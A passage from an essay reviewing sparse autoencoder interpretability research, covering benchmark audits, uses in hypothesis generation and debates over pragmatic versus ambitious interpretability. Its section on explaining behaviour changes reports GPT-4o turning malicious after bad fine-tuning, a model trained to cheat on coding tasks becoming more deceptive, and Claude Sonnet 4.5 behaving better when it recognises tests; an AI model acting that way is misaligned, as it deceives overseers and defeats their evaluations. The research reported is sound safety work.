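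Four of those seven scores were basic statistics: reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine between the activations and their reconstruction, and the share of latents in use. The first three measure nearly the same thing. Only sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL measured the latents' quality. On SCR with ten latents turned off, each seed gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each design once would have picked a winner largely by chance.

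Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the quality measures, and attributes this to its larger collection of datasets and more careful probe training. But shuffling the decoder directions also left its score unchanged, so the score does not measure whether a latent's direction is right for steering.

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs without overturning it. SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which these SAEs had done best. But Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results with 20 latents turned off, a setting where SCR still correlated positively with true quality in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. They also found margins of 30–40% on SCR and absorption, much larger than the differences that are too small to detect from single runs. On the artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction.

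Korznikov and colleagues had found the reverse on SynthSAEBench data, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the features worst of four designs. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents went almost unused at low L0, and changed the training procedure to reduce this.

### Why reconstruction error is tempting to optimise

Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the audit. Chanin divided the spread between different SAEs by the fluctuation within each SAE's training run. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for autointerpretability. Reconstruction error also ranked the four similar Matryoshka SAEs in the same order with every seed.

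Reconstruction error varies little between training runs, which makes research easier. If a small change to an SAE lowers the error, one training run is usually enough to detect it, and the researcher can move on to the next idea. With a noisier measure, the researcher would have to train several SAEs to test each idea, and averaging over four times as many runs only halves the noise. Reconstruction error also requires no labelled data or second language model.

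But a consistent measure can still lack validity. Of the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the one with the fewest nested groups always had the best reconstruction error, but the one with two smaller groups per step always scored best on sae-probes with five latents. Someone who optimised reconstruction would get a clear and repeatable answer, and would keep reducing the nesting whatever that did to the latents.

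Matching Pursuit SAEs are a more extreme case. On SynthSAEBench, they had the best explained variance of the five designs but were poor at recovering the true features. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the activations still unexplained and subtracting its contribution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions, which changes how much the features' directions overlap. With more overlap, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their latents matched the true features less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs appear to use the overlap to rebuild the activations from latents that aren't the features that produced them.

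This shows that reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. Not every step-by-step or search-based encoder fails, though, since Choi and colleagues' search recovered artificial features almost perfectly. The artificial data also favoured SAEs because every feature was a single direction. Real models may contain structures that this data leaves out.

Chanin still recommends reporting reconstruction error by default and rates its agreement with the known features as high. That rating is hard to reconcile with the results for Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs. Differences in L0, the number of active latents, may explain it. Within a design, raising L0 lowers the error and often improves the match with the known features, so the two can agree across a mixed group of SAEs even if the design with the lowest error isn't the best one.

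### How noise can hide a relationship

Noisy measures also make real relationships look weaker. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of the variation in two scores that are not noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂).

Suppose interpretability and steering have a true correlation of 0.75, but 40% of the variation in each score is noise. The observed correlation would be 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.30, which is what *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports. Without the noise, the coefficient would be about 0.54, and the two scores would rank 77% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order instead of 65%.

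The 40% is only an illustration, and the real share probably differs between measures. Autointerpretability scores changed little when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE. Steering scores may be noisier, because they depend on an AI judge's ratings of responses to a few instructions per latent, and they averaged only 0.13 to 0.17 on a scale up to 2. The study also trained only one SAE for each combination of model, design and sparsity, so chance differences between training runs affected both scores. More runs would reduce this noise, but an SAE with shuffled directions would still get the same autointerpretability score as the original.

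## What have sparse autoencoders been useful for?

Probing and steering both start from a concept the researcher has already named, such as harmful intent or baseball. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains SAEs' poor results. They say SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question. For example, an editor may know what surprise is without knowing that headlines mentioning it get more clicks.

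Probes and prompts are hard to beat when a researcher knows which concept to look for, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations and chat models already follow instructions well. SAEs are more useful when the concept is unknown. Unlike probes and prompts, they supply thousands of candidate concepts, and a researcher can pick out the ones that differ between two groups of texts or predict some outcome. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* offers theoretical support for this use. It derives the SAE training objective from a statistical model of the themes in a collection of texts, and concludes that latents are themes rather than directions for steering.

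Peng and colleagues also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. An "animal" latent that doesn't activate on pigs makes a poor detector, but a researcher can still use it to form the hypothesis that stories about animals are popular. The researcher can then have a language model mark every story that mentions an animal, and use those labels to test the hypothesis without the SAE. This check catches false hypotheses, but it can't help when the researcher never forms a hypothesis because the SAE has no latent for the concept.

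Peng and Movva developed one of the methods they count as a success, and they drew their distinction after most of the results were available. Their argument is more convincing if it holds in individual cases, where simpler methods might have led to the same discovery.

### Finding faults in datasets

The harmful-intent project at Google DeepMind had one positive result, which was that sparse autoencoders helped the team find a flaw in their data. Smith and colleagues had taken their harmless and harmful requests from different collections. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

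Kantamneni and colleagues found that a linear probe can expose such faults too. One of their datasets mixed texts by people with texts by ChatGPT. A single autoencoder latent separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too scored highest on punctuation. This shows that the probe could have exposed the fault, but the researchers already knew what to look for and might otherwise have missed it.

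Another of their datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labelled grammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators had people check its labels, the disagreement was only 13%, so the language models may have been wrong about some of the 25%. A linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences.

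On sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than the linear probe did, because the probe had been trained on the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the probe where the labels were right. The latent is therefore more useful for finding labelling mistakes than for judging grammar.

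Kantamneni and colleagues see two other reasons to use SAEs for this work. First, public websites already have descriptions of many latents that researchers can read. Second, a linear probe combines all its evidence into one score, so its top examples mostly reflect the strongest pattern, while separate latents can reveal several patterns.

### Generating hypotheses about texts

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, gave discovery a more formal test. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. It has three steps:

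1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only 20 latents in use.
3. Have a language model describe each of the 20 from texts that activate it strongly and weakly. Each description becomes a hypothesis.

To test the hypotheses, another language model read new texts and marked which of them fitted each description. The SAE played no part in this step. The researchers then entered all 20 hypotheses into one regression and counted those that still predicted the outcome, with a strict threshold (*p* < 0.0025) to allow for testing 20 at once. They did this for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, and gave three other methods the same test:

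| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| NLParam | Units of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model shown labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 |

In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from SAEs passed, compared with 24 for the next best method. HypotheSAEs used up to 200,000 texts, while NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 because they take so much computing. But all the methods had the full set of headlines, where the SAE's lead was largest. Peng and colleagues also report that selecting coordinates of the embeddings without an SAE gave worse hypotheses, so the SAE itself contributed to the result.

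Some of the findings were also new. Movva and colleagues compared their findings with a published list of phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. The phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74.

A hypothesis can pass the test without being informative. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural formula. Republicans held the majority in that Congress, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the proceedings more than what the party believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for such factors when they select latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same approach to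 find signs of AI-written text and builds strong classifiers from them.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE to study what language models write and the data they are trained on. They ran every text, whatever its source, through the same Llama model and recorded which SAE latents were active. When they compared the answers of different chatbots, they found larger differences using the latents than a language model found by reading the answers, and the cost was between a half and an eighth as much. A separate language model confirmed each difference by checking the answers directly.

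Jiang and colleagues' most complete case concerns Tulu-3, an open language model. In 10,000 of its training examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the response, because many answers to mathematical problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model used to search the same data for correlations missed this one. The researchers then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to write the sentence. It did so most often for problems that had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems of that kind. The Llama chat model they tested for comparison never used the sentence.

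The test on new prompts confirmed the finding without using the SAE. The SAE may not have been needed for the discovery either, because the sentence recurs word for word and a simple count of repeated phrases might also have found it.

Another of their experiments, which searched collections of text for properties that a user had named, fits the argument of Peng and colleagues less well. The concept was known in advance, yet SAEs generally matched or beat the other search methods. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search returned a text about repetition, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating the same French words. The SAE did best on texts similar to its training data. SAEs can therefore do as well as other methods even when the concept is known in advance, particularly when it is a matter of style and the user has no labelled examples.

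### Explaining a change in a model's behaviour

SAEs can also help explain why a model's behavior changed. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it was asked for ways to make money quickly and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

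The OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. Then they steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the text incoherent. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their bad behaviour.

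The strongest latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm. These findings suggested that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the model did too.

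Evidence from outside the SAE also supports this account. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open models, and steering with single latents made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the personas existed before any harmful training, because it identifies persona directions before that training and compares them with random directions.

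Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues found a similar direction with a simpler method, taking a difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. A difference of means doesn't come with a description, but a researcher could look for texts that score highly along it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their linear probe. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods, though they don't measure the time saved.

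The toxic persona latent may also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. The test detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The rise at 5% doesn't prove that the model was already misaligned, because the test may have been right. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks gives better evidence. It also scored zero on the test, but the latent was more active than in a version that had not learned to cheat, and further tests found that the cheating model was more deceptive.

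In this case the researchers already knew about the bad behaviour and had questions that brought it out. They also ranked the latents using only the training data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. Someone who did not know what was wrong would have had to read all 100 descriptions and guess which mattered.

In a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, the investigators did not know what was wrong with the model. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. This is stronger evidence for SAEs if teams with other tools did worse or took longer. Smith and colleagues cite the exercise as an example of the exploratory work for which they still consider SAEs promising.

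Researchers have also made discoveries about ordinary behaviour. Peng and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. The model ended one line with "grab it" and the next with "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by changing the activations. A linear probe could have shown this only if somebody had suspected planning and guessed which words to look for.

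### Would better scores have predicted these successes?

Most of these studies used a single SAE, so they cannot show whether one with a lower reconstruction error would have found more. Movva and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and chose the one whose latents best predicted the outcome on validation data. For headlines, they chose a pair of SAEs with 288 latents in total. The AUROC for predicting clicks was 0.08 lower with these latents than with the original embeddings, so the latents had lost useful information. A larger SAE normally reconstructs embeddings better, but here it did not predict clicks any better. The researchers suspect they had too few headlines to train a larger one.

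The quality of the descriptions mattered more clearly. Movva and colleagues proved a result that connects it to the goal. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts that have some property and texts that do not, ignoring its sign, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

*S*(description) ≥ *S*(latent) − δ,

where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts that do not fit the description and that do not activate the latent).

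Suppose 70% of the headlines that activate a latent are popular, compared with 45% of the rest, so *S*(latent) is 0.25. If the latent is active on a tenth of headlines, and its description also fits a tenth, with precision and recall of 0.9, then δ is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. The share of popular headlines must then differ by at least 0.14 between those that fit the description and the rest. With precision and recall of 0.7, δ is 0.33, which is larger than *S*(latent), so the result no longer guarantees any difference.

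The guarantee depends on how much the two tenths overlap. They share nine in ten headlines in the first case but only seven in ten in the second.

An experiment on the restaurant reviews supported the same conclusion. The researchers wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 latents and scored them by how well they separated texts that activated the latent strongly from texts that activated it weakly. The best-scoring descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst-scoring explained 61%. For 17 of the 20 latents, the higher-scoring description also predicted ratings better. This supports using such a score to choose between descriptions of the same latent, but it doesn't show that an SAE with a higher average score will lead to more discoveries. The score also left out texts that did not activate the latent, so a high score does not establish the precision and recall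 that the proof requires.

A useful latent can have a poor description. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Wang and colleagues identified the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o. One had the description "mixed-genre textual corpus", which would hardly help anyone predict when it is active. They add that many of the ten respond to the character of a long passage, and that the tokens on which they are active have no obvious connection to the concept. A fuzzing test, which checks whether the right tokens are marked, might therefore give such latents low scores. Wang and colleagues found the ten by ranking latents by how much their activation had changed and then testing how each one affected the model's answers.

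## Did researchers solve an easier problem than the one they meant to solve?

The charge against interpretability research is that researchers wanted to understand what networks compute, but had no correct answers to check their work against, and instead competed to improve scores that a program could calculate. According to the charge, they tested only later whether better scores came with better understanding. This partly fits both attribution maps and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but in different ways.

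### Checking the charge against the record

| Step | Attribution maps | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answers | Nobody had the correct map for a photograph | Nobody had a list of the features in a language model |
| A convenient number | Several, such as overlap with the object and deletion curves | Reconstruction error at a given L0 |
| Competition | On these scores, but also on appearance and axioms | On the curve of error against L0, especially in 2024 |
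| Late tests | Five years from the first gradient maps (2013) to the sanity checks (2018) | About a year from the first papers (autumn 2023) to comparisons with other methods (October 2024) |

SAE researchers knew that they had no correct answers to check SAEs against. Kantamneni and colleagues cite this as a reason for testing SAEs on downstream tasks, and the 2024 paper by Templeton and colleagues has a section called "Inability to Evaluate".

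The main difference between the two histories is that attribution researchers narrowed their goal at the start, while SAE researchers kept the wider goal in view. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank pixels and did so. Problems arose when people used the rankings to answer wider questions, such as whether to trust a model. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic described the work on superposition as a foundation for later research and wrote that researchers should keep sight of what the foundation was for.

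The best evidence that researchers competed on a convenient metric comes from researchers who took part. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging its SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity instead of on tasks. The team had hoped SAEs would make any activation interpretable. It found designs with lower reconstruction error, but did not know how low the error had to be or what lowering it would let anyone do.

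Some tests came early, but they did not become a standard that later methods had to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their husky classifier to students in 2016, in the same paper that introduced LIME. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random network in 2023, in one of the first SAE papers.

### Critics who objected early

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, began a series of critical posts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* in February 2023, months before the first papers on SAEs for language models. His *EIS XIII* (2024) responded to Templeton and colleagues on the day their paper appeared. He praised their "brilliant experiments" but objected that they relied on hand-picked examples and did not show that SAEs could compete with other methods on practical tasks.

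In a comment, Casper said researchers still needed to choose some changes to a model's behaviour in advance, use an SAE to make them, and compare the results with those from fine-tuning, steering and other methods. AxBench made a similar comparison the following year, although it took its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents.

Casper had also published ten predictions about the paper two weeks before it came out, each with a probability *p*. The paper earned 1 − *p* for each predicted thing it did and −*p* for each it did not do, so

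score = number of things done − Σ*p*.

By Casper's count, the paper did three of the ten things and scored −0.74. Casper's probabilities must therefore have added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of expectations by less than one item. Those expectations were already low, since Casper had given each of the seven things the paper did not do a probability below 50%.

*EIS XIII* also raises a concern about how the public understands such results. The venture capital firm a16z had told the British Parliament and the US president that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. Commenters replied that the firm was to blame, because Anthropic's researchers had said that much remained to be done. One signer of the letter to the president later admitted the claim was false.

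Other critics made similar points. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls Grad-CAM pretty but says the writer has never seen anyone use it in industry, while conceding that this remark rests more on feeling than on argument. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, one participant objected that even after the first SAE results, current work failed to explain much of models' performance. The objection was therefore available to SAE researchers before most of the competition over reconstruction error began. Casper, for one, wrote that SAE research was not "misguided" and did not conclude that it should stop.

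### Was it a reasonable bet?

Several researchers said openly that their measures were provisional. Bricken and colleagues reported that they had not found a satisfactory numerical measure, and Gao and colleagues wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications. Some of the same researchers later ran tests whose results counted against the methods. Been Kim, who wrote the 2017 paper on evaluation with Finale Doshi-Velez, also worked on the 2018 sanity checks and on ROAR. Senthooran Rajamanoharan led the design of the Gated SAE and then worked on both studies in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes.

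Subhash and Josh write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several times they found a promising result, looked for a stronger baseline, and saw most or all of the advantage disappear. *Circuits Updates* (2024) included Anthropic's own evaluations of how interpretable its features were. After Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on random networks score well, a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* pointed out that researchers had used random networks as a control since 2023. The commenter conceded that "maybe we did go astray", but not for the reasons in that paper.

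Christopher Potts of Stanford University gives a broader defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used their attribution method to find a better image classifier. Later discoveries about how language models work internally led to improvements in a different kind of network. These successes do not show that the usual scores were good guides. Zeiler and Fergus succeeded because they learned something about their classifier, regardless of how their method would have scored on a deletion curve.

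Researchers also set no date for checking whether the bet was working. Google DeepMind's team says that in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, though it did learn something useful, that the method still worked on much larger models. A measure stays provisional only if its users decide when to test it and what result would make them stop using it.

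### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In their March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues distinguished two hopes for SAEs. The first is that the latents are the true concepts inside a model. They thought current SAEs were far from this, and were unsure whether such concepts exist. The second is that SAEs give an approximation good enough to explain a strange failure or detect deception. The second hope is harder to rule out because an SAE can have many faults and still be good enough for these uses.

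They therefore reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with such ambitious tasks, SAEs "should enable us to do something new today". They looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They would have seen reason to keep improving an SAE that had only come close to the baseline, as long as it worked in a meaningfully different way.

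The team wrote that its results on harmful intent were not enough on their own to change its plans. It also considered the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering from Kantamneni, Farrell, Wu and their colleagues, and the shortage of clear successes. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where SAEs beat simpler methods. It gave basic SAE research a lower priority, speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and advised those who continued to focus much less on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

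Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had also become less hopeful about interpretability as a whole. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda no longer saw a path to "deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, turns these lessons into a general approach. It recommends that researchers pick a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that tracks progress toward it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but it suggests they set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found.

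The essay's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a steering vector that represented this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Google DeepMind adds that the vector might have caused some of the bad behaviour by containing concepts related to misalignment, although the team doubts this.

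The essay answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?". The team accepts that it has given up on reverse engineering whole networks, but not on making advanced AI safe. In 2024 its goal was still understanding, but it measured understanding badly. It later began changing the goal too, which makes success easier to measure but does not show how to measure understanding.

### The case for full understanding

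Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on scaling SAEs, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking personally and not for the company. Gao still wants to understand fully how networks work, and argues that a programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time may form a misleading picture, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on a different kind of AI.

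Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress, but thinks they can get it by making the measures stricter. In one strict test, they would replace a model's activations with those predicted from their written explanations, and check whether the model still performs as well. In another, they would disable everything outside the circuit they think is responsible for a behaviour, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use less strict ones for now.

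Gao concedes that researchers are working on easier problems, but regards those problems as steps towards the hard one and gives circuits as an example of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is inexact because they used new models, which they had trained to have sparse connections. Gao also says that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

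One commenter doubted that anyone could reach the goal, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn it, and asked how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for a good but uncertain answer. A more sympathetic commenter argued that the approaches differ in what happens when developers act on the results. Developers who keep choosing models that pass a detector may end up with models whose problems it misses, while someone who knows what caused a problem could correct it directly.

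Another commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that a ten-year deadline would have served them poorly. The essay grants that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that too many already do because they enjoy that kind of work. Neither side has a count of how many researchers take each approach, and the team admits it finds this hard to judge.

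### A downstream task is also a proxy

A linear probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly, but its weights do not explain what the model treats as harmful or how it uses that information. When an SAE scores lower than such a probe, it is worse at classification, which is another proxy for understanding.

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post explained how a good SAE could score worse than a probe. Suppose the model has its own concept, "schmarmful", that has a 0.98 correlation with harmfulness as the test defines it. An SAE that finds this concept exactly will still make some mistakes on the test that a probe trained on the same kind of labels can learn to avoid. Yet the SAE's concept might better predict how the model behaves. The commenter therefore suggested checking whether an SAE can predict what the model will do next, such as refuse a request.

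Atticus Geiger makes a similar distinction in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, saying that predicting and controlling models are not the core of mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, researchers could judge explanations by fit rather than task performance, although a definition alone doesn't give them a practical test for a large model.

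DeepMind's argument holds up against part of this objection. It assumes only that a real advance in understanding should make some useful things possible, so repeated failure to find any counts against the advance. This can be true even if classification is not the same thing as understanding. Smith and colleagues say that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, but several might add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method that is a real advance would beat the baseline on 30% of fair tasks, and one that is not would do so on 5%. A single loss is then about 1.4 times as likely (0.95 / 0.70) if the method is not an advance, and four independent losses are about 3.4 times as likely.

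The four tasks where SAEs lost all used concepts named in advance, and Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be weak on such tasks. The losses were therefore not independent, and we may learn little more from four of them than from one. They are strong evidence against using SAEs for those tasks, but weaker evidence that SAEs reveal nothing about models.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments on Smith and colleagues' post that a better task would be one the simpler method cannot attempt. Marks and colleagues had worked with biographies like those in the SCR test, from which a probe could not learn gender separately from profession. A person could still find the gender latents by reading their descriptions, and turn them off. But a simple method that deleted certain words also did well, which Marks took as a sign that the task was easier than expected. Someone who replied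 also doubted that developers would often be unable to collect the data needed to separate gender from profession.

Tasks can also test an explanation directly. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, an experiment can check whether removing that direction stops it refusing. Hiding a goal in a model and asking investigators to find it comes closer still to testing understanding, but how well it does so depends on what the investigators are given. Google DeepMind notes that in the 2025 auditing exercise, they received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search.

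*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post from 2026, warns that judging interpretability by tasks will repeat the original mistake. If researchers keep only the methods that beat a baseline, they will end up with "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". The warning is fair, and Google DeepMind's own example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions supports a similar point. But tasks have one advantage over reconstruction error as a proxy. A probe that detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody learns anything from it, whereas an SAE with a low error may be useless.

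### What researchers have done since

Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs. Three weeks after its essay, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a second public collection of SAEs and related tools for its open models.

Anthropic has kept developing SAEs. A study in its May *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Whether a feature steers behaviour is a more practical question than how well an SAE copies activations. In June, Anthropic called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over a turn of conversation. Anthropic asks readers to treat both updates as informal notes, not finished papers.

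Others have looked for a position between Nanda's and Gao's. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, says that both "get at something important but also both miss something". It credits the pragmatic approach with grounding research in actual behaviour and data, and presents a method called Predictive Concept Decoders. The ambitious programme has also continued, often on very small models. A post from January 2026 collects networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has interpreted yet.

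The 2026 work on neurons casts doubt on the reason for building SAEs, but it still uses the old measures. Arora and colleagues compared the sparsity of neurons and SAE latents, and traced circuits through them with gradient-based attribution, the kind of method researchers first used to rank pixels.
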